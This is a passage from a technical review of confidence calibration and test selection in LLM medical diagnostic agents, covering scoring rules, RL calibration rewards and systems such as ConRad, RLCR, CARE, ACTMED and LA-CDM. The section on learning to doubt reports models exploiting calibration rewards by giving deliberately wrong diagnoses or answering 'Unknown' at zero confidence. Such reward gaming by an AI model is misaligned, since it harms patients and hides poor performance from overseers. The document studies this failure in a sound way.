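| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.619 | 0.62 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.587 | 0.62 |

The Brier score combines two things. If a share $w_k$ of patients get confidence $c_k$, and the agent is right about a fraction $a_k$ of them, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k (1 - a_k).$$

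The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second falls as the agent gets better at separating safe diagnoses from doubtful ones. The original agent scores $0.01 + 0.20$ and the constant one $0 + 0.21$, so their totals are equal, but only the original agent helps a clinician decide which diagnoses to check. It seems best to report both ECE and AUC, since neither can replace the other.

### Risk-coverage curves

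A risk-coverage curve is easier to relate to practice when an agent can escalate cases. Coverage is the share of cases the agent keeps rather than escalates, and risk is the error rate among them. The agent in the example has a risk of 30% if it keeps all ten patients and 20% if it keeps only the five for whom it reports 0.9. The agent that always reports 0.7 can only choose at random which patients to keep, so its risk stays at about 30% at any coverage. In the hospital cases from Zhang and colleagues, keeping only the diagnoses on which repeated runs agreed reduced risk from 9.4% to 1.1% and lowered coverage to 49%.

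The curve depends only on how the agent ranks its cases by confidence. Changing confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.6 keeps the same ranking, so the curve stays the same. It therefore shows what a hospital would gain from escalating cases, but not whether the agent is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2026) describes ConRad, a system that writes reports on chest X-rays and can give each sentence a confidence from 0 to 10. An automatic judge checked whether the radiologist's report supported each of ConRad's sentences.

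| Sentences kept | Coverage before training | Unsupported | Coverage with ConRad | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.5% | 100% | 57.9% |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 99% | 57.4% | 73% | 52.9% |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 84% | 55.3% | 33% | 44.0% |
| Confidence of 10 | 22% | 55.3% | 0.8% | 35.8% |

Before training, the confidence scores were almost useless, because discarding more than three quarters of the sentences barely changed the error rate. ConRad's scores are informative, but no cut-off makes this small model safe, because more than a third of the 53 sentences with full confidence still lacked support. Removing doubtful sentences also removes true findings. When only those 53 sentences remained, the score for the whole report fell from 0.262 to 0.097. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore suggest flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead of deleting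 them.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Many recent LLMs learn to reason through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p$ whatever confidence the model reports, so the reward gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately. Declining to answer earns 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

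Their results support this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In some questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer. Training with the simple reward raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but left an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. These are the figures one would expect from a model that is wrong 37% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

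### A reward for honest confidence

A different reward makes honesty the best policy. If the model reports a confidence $c$, it receives $\log c$ when its answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ when it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$R(c) = p \log c + (1-p)\log(1-c).$$

Its slope is

$$R'(c) = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c},$$

which is zero only when $p(1-c) = (1-p)c$, or $c = p$. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability. With $p = 0.7$ and natural logarithms, reporting 0.7 earns an average of −0.61, reporting 0.5 earns −0.69, and reporting 0.99 earns −1.39. The last model gains a little each time it is right, but loses 4.6 each time it is wrong.

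A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another. Its reward is $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, and the slope of the expected reward is $2(p-c)$, which is again zero at $c = p$. With $p = 0.7$, a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected reward of −0.21 and a confidence of 0.99 gives −0.29, so the Brier reward penalizes overconfidence less than the logarithmic reward does. The Brier reward also stays finite at a confidence of 0 or 1. The logarithmic reward does not, so designers who use it have to keep the confidence slightly away from both values.

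*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained LLMs with the logarithmic reward. The main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answered trivia questions and then stated a confidence from 0 to 10. During training, the reward affected only how the model chose this number. The table compares the result with three of the ten alternatives the paper tested. The probe in the table is a separate small network that reads the LLM's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right.

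| Method | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement between samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Separate probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

A much simpler method might also have produced the large fall in ECE. A designer could record how often the untrained model is right when it gives a confidence of 9 out of 10, and replace every 9 with that figure. The paper's main comparisons do not include this correction. It could not have raised the AUC much, because it would leave the ranking of the answers almost unchanged. The rise in AUC from 0.586 to 0.859 is therefore better evidence than the fall in ECE that the model learned to identify which of its answers were doubtful.

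Four other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, also improved. Their ECE after training ranged from 0.026 to 0.148, and the probe had a lower ECE for each. Reinforcement learning therefore isn't the only way to obtain calibrated confidence, and in these tests it didn't achieve the lowest ECE. Its practical advantage is that the LLM outputs its confidence directly, in a few extra tokens, without a second network.

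ConRad extends the same reward to X-ray reports, which can be partly right. It replaces the right-or-wrong label with an automatic quality score $s$ between 0 and 1, so the reward becomes $s \log c + (1-s)\log(1-c)$. The best confidence is then the report's expected quality, not the probability that all of it is correct. Training on 3,000 reports lowered the ECE from 0.642 to 0.106, compared with 0.121 for a probe and 0.206 for a model trained to copy the quality scores. Measured against the average rating of three raters on 50 reports, ConRad's ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.537 for the original model. However, its AUC for identifying reports in which a majority of raters accepted every sentence was only 0.61, so its confidence would be a weak basis for deciding which reports a radiologist could skip.

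### Learning to doubt without learning to diagnose

*Rewarding Doubt* and ConRad use the reward to train only the agent's confidence, not its answers. Training both with the logarithmic reward alone can favor deliberately wrong diagnoses. An agent that has a 70% chance of being right and reports that confidence receives an average reward of −0.61. If it instead gives a diagnosis it knows to be absurd and reports a confidence close to 0, it receives almost 0, the highest possible reward, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

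Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models can learn to exploit rewards for calibration. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics and reading questions. On the easiest problems in one mathematics set, the model reached 95% accuracy when trained with a reward for correct answers, but less than 0.1% when trained with the logarithmic or Brier reward alone. Some models that exploited the reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

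Adding 1 point for a correct answer does not always solve the problem. With the logarithmic reward, the expected total for an honest answer is $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. For a patient whose most likely diagnosis has a probability of 60%, the agent would expect −0.07 from an honest answer and about 0 from a deliberately wrong one. It would answer wrongly on purpose for difficult patients and still do well on easy ones, so its overall accuracy might not look alarming. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern on reading questions from which they had removed some of the sources. Accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% with the reward for correct answers alone and 2% with the combined reward, compared with 63% and 20% on the easiest. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term to about a fifth restored the accuracy.

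Damani and colleagues avoid the flaw by adding the Brier reward to the point for a correct answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The total is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with $p$ and is never negative, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is right. Doubling the weight of the Brier term would make the expected reward negative when that probability is below 50%.

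| Training of Qwen2.5 | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The classifier is a second LLM trained to predict whether the first one is right, so using it roughly doubles the computation. RLCR matched or beat it with one model. Part of the gain came from prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a confidence score. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. But adding the same analysis to the model rewarded just for correct answers lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by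 also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

None of these questions was medical, but one test revealed a problem that matters for an agent weighing several possible diseases. Damani and colleagues asked the model the same question several times and added up the confidence it gave to each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions. A diagnostic agent with this problem might give appendicitis 80% in one run and an inflamed gallbladder 70% in the next. Each number could look reasonable on its own, but they add up to 150%, so they don't form a probability distribution.

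The rewards are also directly linked to action thresholds. In a test with threshold $t$, a correct diagnosis scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong diagnosis loses $t/(1-t)$, the same odds used in the net benefit formula. The agent should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is above $t$. Tan and colleagues show that averaging this test over many thresholds, with any positive weights, produces a proper scoring rule that also encourages correct answers. With weights of $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR gives low thresholds more weight than high ones. A hospital could in principle choose weights that concentrate on the thresholds its clinicians use, so that the agent learns to be most accurate where a small error would change the decision.

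Different weights can also push an imperfect model toward caution. Every proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence most, but some penalise a small overestimate more than an equally small underestimate. In most of the experiments by Tan and colleagues, models trained with such rules were less overconfident than the others.

### CARE and medical images

*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a confidence reward to questions about medical images. They took a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that can read images and trained it to imitate worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the required format, with an extra term for confidence. The table compares CARE with the best result among six other medical models on each measure.

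| Question set | CARE accuracy | Best other accuracy | CARE ECE | Best other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 76.7% | 67.9% | 0.202 | 0.264 |
| SLAKE (mixed images) | 87.3% | 83.1% | 0.115 | 0.181 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 68.9% | 65.2% | 0.290 | 0.383 |

CARE comes first on every measure, but its confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. It adds the confidence $c$ after a right answer and subtracts half of $c$ after a wrong one. The expected value is

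$$pc - 0.5(1-p)c = (1.5p - 0.5)\,c,$$

which increases with $c$ whenever $p$ is above one third. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, an honest confidence earns 0.04 and full confidence earns 0.10. The reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty about answers that are more likely wrong than right.

The published figures suggest that this may have happened. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, CARE's average confidence was between 97% and 99% on all three sets. Its ECE would then be close to its error rate, and would fall mainly because the model made fewer mistakes. The comparison with the untrained model fits this explanation, since training raised accuracy on open-ended SLAKE questions by 37 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 34. Du and colleagues report that confidence rose during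 training, and they interpret the lower ECE as better alignment between confidence and accuracy. They don't compare CARE with the same model trained without the confidence term, which they would need to do to separate the two explanations.

CARE's confidence measure adds to the problem. It averages the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, and in Ren and colleagues' work the same kind of average gave a wrong diagnosis a score of 0.754. The model also writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it. Damani and colleagues found that this inflated the answer's probability in their tests, where the measure had an ECE of 0.36.

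It is also unclear whether a single model can achieve CARE's headline results. They match the scores of two versions, one trained in both stages and used for open-ended questions, and the other trained only by reinforcement learning and used for questions with a fixed set of answers. On the fixed-answer radiology questions, the two-stage version was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the version trained only by reinforcement learning.

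### Rewarding disagreement on ambiguous scans

All these rewards treat the recorded diagnosis as the truth. Experts often disagree on ultrasound scans, and a model that learns to reproduce one expert's label with full confidence hides that disagreement. *Look-Closer-Then-Diagnose* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that accounts for it. The model locates the suspicious area, zooms in on it, and then gives a diagnosis. During training it does this eight times for each image, and the share of runs that give the most common answer serves as its confidence.

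For a clear image, the model earns the reward if at least six of the eight runs agree on the correct answer. For an ambiguous image, it earns the reward if fewer than six agree, whatever the answers are. In the liver images and all the test sets, an image counted as clear when two sonographers gave the same diagnosis. The labels for the breast training images came from existing notes such as "somewhat clear".

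Zhou and colleagues trained the model on breast and liver images and tested it on 120 images each of the breast, liver and thyroid. They did not train it on thyroid images. The table compares the model with MedVLM-R1, a model trained on the ultrasound data with a reward for accuracy. Alignment is the share of images on which the model's runs agreed with one another when the sonographers agreed, and disagreed when the sonographers disagreed.

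| Organ | Model | Accuracy on clear images | ECE | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | MedVLM-R1 | 53.4% | 0.40 | 55.4% |
| Liver | New model | 69.3% | 0.13 | 67.9% |
| Breast | MedVLM-R1 | 85.7% | 0.14 | 50.0% |
| Breast | New model | 86.9% | 0.09 | 69.2% |
| Thyroid | MedVLM-R1 | 71.8% | 0.30 | 49.4% |
| Thyroid | New model | 71.8% | 0.14 | 83.4% |

Unlike CARE, this study separates the effect of the reward from the rest of the training. With a reward for accuracy alone, the zooming model reached 56.1% alignment and 68.2% accuracy on liver images. With the new reward, it reached 67.9% alignment and 69.3% accuracy. The new reward changed when the model was consistent but had little effect on how often it was right. The difference in alignment amounts to about 14 of 120 images, so the result needs a larger test.

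The thyroid result is the most encouraging because the organ was new to the model. An agent could run such a model eight times and escalate the scan if fewer than six answers agree. If the agent ran it only once, it could not tell when the answers would have conflicted.

For ambiguous images, the model is also rewarded for any disagreement among its answers, even when they include diagnoses that no sonographer would consider. If one expert calls a lump benign and the other calls it malignant, a model that splits its answers between those two diagnoses would earn the same reward as one that also suggests a normal scan. A stricter reward could require the answers to match the experts' opinions, but that would take more than two sonographers per image. Agreement between two experts is also weaker evidence than a biopsy, since both can make the same mistake.

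### New patients and incomplete cases

A proper scoring rule trains a model to report calibrated probabilities for the cases in its training data, but even perfect calibration there may not hold elsewhere. Suppose an agent learned to interpret the earlier test (90% sensitivity, 80% specificity) in a clinic where half the patients had the disease. It would correctly report an 82% probability of disease after a positive result. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients have the disease, it would still report 82%, but only a third of the patients who test positive would have it.

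When only the frequency of the disease has changed, a designer can correct the odds without retraining:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}} = 4.5 \times \frac{1/9}{1} = 0.5,$$

which is a probability of one third. This fails if the test also behaves differently in the new patients, or if they have diseases the agent has never met.

In the experiments, calibration usually got worse on new material but remained better than before training. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other six sets, where the untrained model's ECE was 0.40. *Rewarding Doubt* trained its model only on trivia, yet the model's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115. Its AUC on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, so its confidence became modestly useful without medical training. On a set of common-sense questions, the ECE did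 not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after), although the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

ConRad is an exception, with a lower ECE on a second collection of X-rays (0.034) than on the hospital data it learned from (0.106). The original model's ECE was also much lower on the second collection (0.310 versus 0.642), so those X-rays may have been easier to report. Good calibration at one new site is encouraging, but a hospital would still have to measure it in its own patients.

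The amount of information changes within a single consultation too. Most of these tests give the model a complete question, while an agent has to decide after each reply whether it knows enough. In tests by Ren and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly linearly as the model received more of each case. When simply asked to state their confidence, both models gave numbers that rose with accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99 on all three datasets. These correlations don't show that confidence matched accuracy. If confidence rose from 85% to 90% and 95% while accuracy rose from 20% to 40% and 60%, the correlation would be perfect, but the agent would be overconfident by 65 points at the start.

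Calculating a single ECE across all stages of a consultation can also hide miscalibration at individual stages. For example, an agent might report 70% confidence both after the second question, when it is right half the time, and after the tenth, when it is right 90% of the time. With equal numbers of predictions at each point, its overall accuracy is 70% and the ECE is zero. Yet it will commit too early in some consultations and ask needless questions in others. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes calculating ECE separately at each turn, which would give 0.20 at both points.

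*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) introduces SufficE, a method that estimates a model's confidence before it answers. The model can either answer or ask for more information, and training adjusts its probability of choosing to answer until it matches the model's success rate with the evidence available so far. On hospital cases and exam questions, this improved the Brier score of all four models tested. The agent should compare this probability with an action threshold rather than use it to set how often it answers. If it has a 70% chance of being right, answering in 70% of such cases would ignore how harmful a mistake would be.

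Calibration is also difficult when none of the diagnoses under consideration is right. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests LLMs on clinical multiple-choice questions that lack a correct option, as well as questions with uncertain or missing information. When the correct option is absent, the only calibrated confidence in each choice is zero. A reward calculated only on questions that contain the right answer doesn't teach a model to recognise when it is absent.

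## How does an agent choose the next test and decide when to stop?

An agent with a calibrated probability for each disease still has to decide which finding to gather next and when to stop. The two main methods are to calculate, before each test, how far the result is likely to change the agent's belief, and to learn a testing policy by working through many cases, with rewards for correct diagnoses reached at low cost. The calculation gives a reason for each test, but it requires predicting the results. A learned policy needs no such predictions and can plan several tests ahead, but the reasons for its choices are harder to inspect.

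### Calculating how much a test will reveal

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, introduce ACTMED, which calculates the likely effect of each test. An LLM first estimates the probability that the patient has a disease. For each test not yet done, it then makes up ten plausible results for that patient and gives a new probability of disease after each one. ACTMED measures how far each new probability $q$ is from the old one, $p$, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

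$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

ACTMED scores each simulated test result by how much it changes the probability. The score is zero if the probability stays the same and grows with the size of the change. ACTMED averages the scores for each test and recommends the test with the highest average. A clinician can accept or override the recommendation. Once the real result arrives, the process starts again.

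Suppose the probability of disease is 10% and two tests are available. Test A, from the earlier examples, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Test B has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, so it misses half the patients with the disease but rarely gives a false positive. The table uses exact probabilities instead of ten simulated results.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
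| Chance of a positive result | 27% | 5.9% |
| Probability of disease after a positive result | 33% | 85% |
| Probability of disease after a negative result | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| KL after a positive result | 0.201 | 1.540 |
| KL after a negative result | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Expected KL | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| Value of information (losses of 1 and 9) | 0.63 | 0.44 |

ACTMED would choose test B by a narrow margin, because its rare positive results change the belief so much. But with the earlier losses of 1 for a needless treatment and 9 for a missed disease, test A is considerably more valuable, since relying on test B would leave half the sick patients untreated. Expected KL counts every change in belief, whether or not it affects treatment. It seems a reasonable guide when all mistakes are about equally harmful, which is seldom true in medicine.

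ACTMED can also account for cost by dividing the expected KL by the logarithm of the test's cost. This correction is weak because a $10,000 test counts as only twice as expensive as a $100 one. In the experiments, every test had the same cost.

### ACTMED's stopping rule

ACTMED treats 50% as the boundary between a positive and a negative diagnosis. It orders another test only if the expected KL is at least as large as the KL of a move part of the way from the current belief to that boundary. The designer chooses the fraction, $\gamma$. (The paper's formula can also be read as measuring the fraction from the boundary, but its explanation and its results, in which a higher $\gamma$ leads to fewer tests, fit this version.)

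In the example, the belief is 10%, so the distance to the boundary is 40 points. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the target is 22%, and a test needs an expected KL of at least 0.062, the KL of moving from 10% to 22%. Test B's expected KL is 0.104, so the agent orders it. If the result is negative, the probability falls to 5.3% and the agent stops, because test A's expected KL is now 0.057, below the required 0.112. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the target is 30% and the required KL is 0.154, so the agent stops without ordering either test.

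Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say the agent stops when no further result would change the prediction. Their rule doesn't guarantee this because it averages over possible results. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent in the example stops even though about one patient in 17 would test positive on test B, and a positive result would raise the probability of disease to 85%.

The fixed boundary of 50% causes a more serious problem. The patient in the example is exactly at the action threshold of 10%, where test A is worth most, but the rule treats that patient as fairly safe because 10% is far from 50%. If a hospital replaced the 50% with its own action threshold, the required KL would be zero at that threshold and would grow with distance from it. The agent would then test the patients whose treatment was in doubt.

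### Can a language model predict test results?

All these calculations depend on the simulated results. To be consistent, the agent's current probability of disease should equal the average of its probabilities after each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. For test A, $0.27 \times 33\% + 0.73 \times 1.4\% = 10\%$, the starting probability. If every possible result would raise the probability of disease, the agent should have raised it already.

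An LLM that produces the two sets of numbers separately may break this rule. In the paper's example, a patient has a 20% probability of kidney disease, which becomes 65% if a creatinine test is high and 22% if it is normal. Both results raise the probability, which cannot happen if the estimates are consistent.

The comparison with entropy points to the same problem. When beliefs are consistent, the expected KL equals the expected fall in entropy, so the two measures must rank tests identically. But in ACTMED's hepatitis experiment with GPT-4o, choosing tests by KL gave 83.9% accuracy and choosing them by entropy gave 77.0%. The gap suggests that the simulated beliefs were inconsistent, although random variation in the samples may have contributed. KL may still be the better choice in practice, but if the beliefs are inconsistent, its score isn't a true measure of information.

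Ten samples can also miss an uncommon result. Test B has a 5.9% chance of being positive, so ten accurate draws would include no positive result 54% of the time, and the test would then look almost useless. The prompt includes an instruction to give unusual values, which is meant to compensate for this but may make them too common.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that the simulated and real values had fairly similar overall distributions, but this doesn't show that the simulations were right for individual patients. Among the weaker models, BioMistral-7B sometimes gave a fractional number of previous pregnancies, and Llama 70B often returned the same value in all ten draws. Llama 70B's accuracy on hepatitis was 69.9% with the tests ACTMED chose, compared with 79.3% with all the results.

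### What ACTMED achieved

The experiments used four datasets. Three cover a single disease each, with 157 patients for chronic kidney disease, 112 for hepatitis C and 768 for diabetes. The fourth has about 110 varied teaching cases, each paired with an artificial patient whose test results point away from the diagnosis. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o. Every method used three tests per patient, except in the row with all results.

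| Choice of tests | Kidney disease | Hepatitis C | Diabetes | Teaching cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTMED | 99.9% | 83.9% | 66.8% | 74.6% |
| LLM chooses at each step | 99.9% | 72.9% | 55.0% | 68.1% |
| LLM chooses three at the start | 99.9% | 75.7% | 54.8% | 72.3% |
| Random | 99.5% | 65.7% | 58.1% | 64.0% |
| All results | 100% | 80.7% | 59.2% | 71.9% |

The kidney cases were too easy to show differences between the methods. The strongest evidence for ACTMED comes from the hepatitis cases, where it also ranked patients better. Its AUC was 0.917, compared with 0.876 using all the test results and 0.805 when the LLM chose the tests itself, step by step.

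The diabetes result is less impressive than it looks, because about 65% of the women in that dataset don't have diabetes and a program that always answered "no" would be nearly as accurate as ACTMED. GPT-4o greatly overestimated the risk, giving women without diabetes an average probability of 55%, and its estimates tended to rise as it saw more results. So ACTMED may be more accurate largely because it shows the model fewer results. Better calibration might have produced part of that gain without changing how the agent chose tests. ACTMED's AUC was 0.803, slightly below the 0.815 when the model saw all results. In the teaching cases, choosing three tests at the start gave a higher AUC than ACTMED (0.838 against 0.791).

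Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested the stopping rule on the three single-disease datasets. With GPT-4o, raising $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the average number of hepatitis tests from 2.67 to 2.27 and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.6%. For diabetes, the average fell from 2.27 to 1.69 tests and accuracy rose by one percentage point. For kidney disease, one test was nearly always enough.

Three clinicians and two senior medical students each reviewed 90 of ACTMED's simulated decisions and, overall, judged 94.5% of them reasonable. This supports using ACTMED as an adviser, but doesn't show that it chose the best tests.

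ACTMED considers one disease at a time and looks only one test ahead. Suppose a disease is present when two markers are both high or both low, and absent when they differ. Neither marker alone changes the belief, so both have an expected KL of zero and the agent orders neither, although together they would determine the diagnosis. The number of LLM calls grows quickly when looking further ahead. With ten available tests and ten samples of each, even one step takes about 200 calls, half to simulate the results and half to update the belief.

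### Learning a testing policy

Reinforcement learning avoids this search by having the agent try many sequences of tests during training. A reward at the end of the case can reinforce an early test that was useful only in combination with a later one.

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) describes two earlier systems that did this with tabular laboratory values. SM-DDPO (2023) fills in missing values with one model, predicts the disease with another, and uses a third to choose the next test or give a diagnosis. ED-Copilot (2024) uses a language model to read the values, and small networks attached to it choose tests and predict the severity of the outcome. It first learns to order tests in a fixed sequence, then uses reinforcement learning to reduce the time they take. Both systems saved resources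 while performing about as well as models that received every result, but neither could read a scan report or a patient's history.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues built LA-CDM to use this text as well. They trained it on MIMIC-CDM, the collection of 2,400 abdominal cases that Hager and colleagues had used to test LLMs without task-specific training. Every patient has appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The records include 5,959 imaging reports and 143,191 laboratory results. They used 80% of the patients for training and 10% each (about 240 patients) for validation and testing.

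LA-CDM divides the work between two agents that share one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. The hypothesis agent reads the findings so far, names the most likely of the four diseases and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent receives the same findings, the hypothesis and the confidence rating, then orders one of 12 examinations or tests, or commits to a diagnosis. If it orders a test, both agents receive the result and the cycle repeats.

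Training rotates through three objectives, with 100 steps on each:

- **Choosing actions.** The decision agent works through whole cases and earns a fixed reward for a correct final diagnosis. It loses points for a wrong diagnosis, for breaking the required format and for the cost of its tests.
- **Forming hypotheses.** The hypothesis agent learns from the correct diagnosis to recognise the disease from whatever findings the decision agent has gathered, including very incomplete ones.
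- **Estimating confidence.** The hypothesis agent receives the logarithmic reward for honest confidence from *Rewarding Doubt*.

The first and third objectives use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several of the agent's attempts at the same task and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

The cost penalty uses prices from the Boston hospital that supplied the records. A CT scan costs $1,306, an ultrasound $1,288, an MRI scan $4,866 and a complete blood count $71. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scaled the prices so that ordering every test would cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. The full price list adds up to $9,890, so ordering a CT scan reduces that reward by about 13%. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis equals the reward for a correct one, the scan is worth ordering when it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 6.6 percentage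 points.

This is a rough version of the value of information, but it omits an important factor: the harm each error does to the patient. LA-CDM's reward penalizes every wrong diagnosis equally, so mistaking appendicitis for diverticulitis counts the same as the reverse.

### What LA-CDM learned

The table averages the four diseases' accuracies so that the common diseases do not dominate. ReAct is a standard method of prompting an untrained model to write out its reasoning before each action.

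| System | Mean accuracy | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all the data | 92.8% | $3,793 |
| LA-CDM | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| LA-CDM without the cost penalty | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Decision agent alone, without the cost penalty | 78.5% | $1,410 |
| ReAct | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| SM-DDPO | 37.0% | not reported |

LA-CDM was more accurate than ReAct and spent $184 less per patient. Its micro F1 score, which is close to accuracy here, was 84.1%, compared with 79.1% for ReAct, a difference of about 12 of the 240 test patients. SM-DDPO did badly because it could not process the scan reports that these diagnoses depend on, and it identified none of the patients with cholecystitis.

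The model that received all the data was 11.5 percentage points more accurate than LA-CDM, but its tests cost almost three times as much, a difference of about $2,500 per patient. At those figures, each additional correct diagnosis would cost about $22,000 in tests. A hospital might well pay that to avoid missing a ruptured appendix, but whether it is worth paying in general depends on how much harm the extra errors do, which the experiment does not measure.

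The policy adapts its choice of test to the patient. For suspected cholecystitis, it most often chose an ultrasound (64.9% of cases), and for suspected appendicitis, a CT scan (85.1%), as guidelines recommend. Its choices also depend on the penalty assigned to each test. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues retrained it with a huge penalty for the complete blood count, the share of cases in which it ordered one fell from 19.2% to 2.5%.

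The results for individual diseases are less certain. After retraining with prices that differed by a few dollars, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.0% for cholecystitis and rose from 75.0% to 83.6% for diverticulitis. Such small price changes are unlikely to have caused this, so much of the variation probably comes from training or from the small number of patients. Accuracy was lowest for pancreatitis (73.5%), perhaps because the list of available tests has no separate entry for pancreatic enzymes.

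### Does LA-CDM's caution follow its confidence?

Training lowered the hypothesis agent's expected calibration error from 0.069 to 0.037 and raised the share of correct hypotheses from 75.7% to 81.9%. The agent's confidence therefore became a better basis for deciding when to stop, but these results do not show that the decision agent used that confidence.

The decision agent is instructed to keep testing until it is "sufficiently confident", but the instructions set no threshold. Its reward depends on the final diagnosis, the format and the cost of tests. No term specifically penalises committing to a diagnosis at a confidence of 3 or ordering another scan at a confidence of 10.

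The reward does give the agent an indirect reason to consider its confidence. At a calibrated confidence of 95%, another test can raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at most 5 percentage points, which is too little to justify a CT scan under the assumption above. At 70%, the scan could easily be justified. An agent that maximised the reward would therefore tend to stop when its confidence was high. But it could also learn a shortcut, such as ordering a CT scan for every patient with pain on the right side and then committing to a diagnosis. With only four diseases, such a shortcut could work well without using confidence at all.

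The paper does not measure how the agent's confidence affects its decision to order another test or stop. It reports neither the confidence at which the agent committed to a diagnosis nor how often it ordered another test at each level of confidence. Removing the hypothesis agent lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5% and hardly changed the cost of tests. But this removed the hypothesis, the confidence and two of the training objectives, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to confidence alone. A more direct experiment would keep the hypothesis but replace the confidence with a random number. If the decision agent still ordered the same tests, that would suggest its test ordering does not depend on confidence.

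One of the paper's examples suggests that confidence does have some influence, which can be harmful. In a patient with cholecystitis, the hypothesis agent quickly became highly confident in a different disease, and the decision agent committed to it without giving a reason. Bani-Harouni and colleagues think overconfidence probably caused this. LA-CDM also cannot escalate or abstain. It has to choose one of the four diseases, so it would always misdiagnose a patient with any other illness.

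### The tests that doctors did not order

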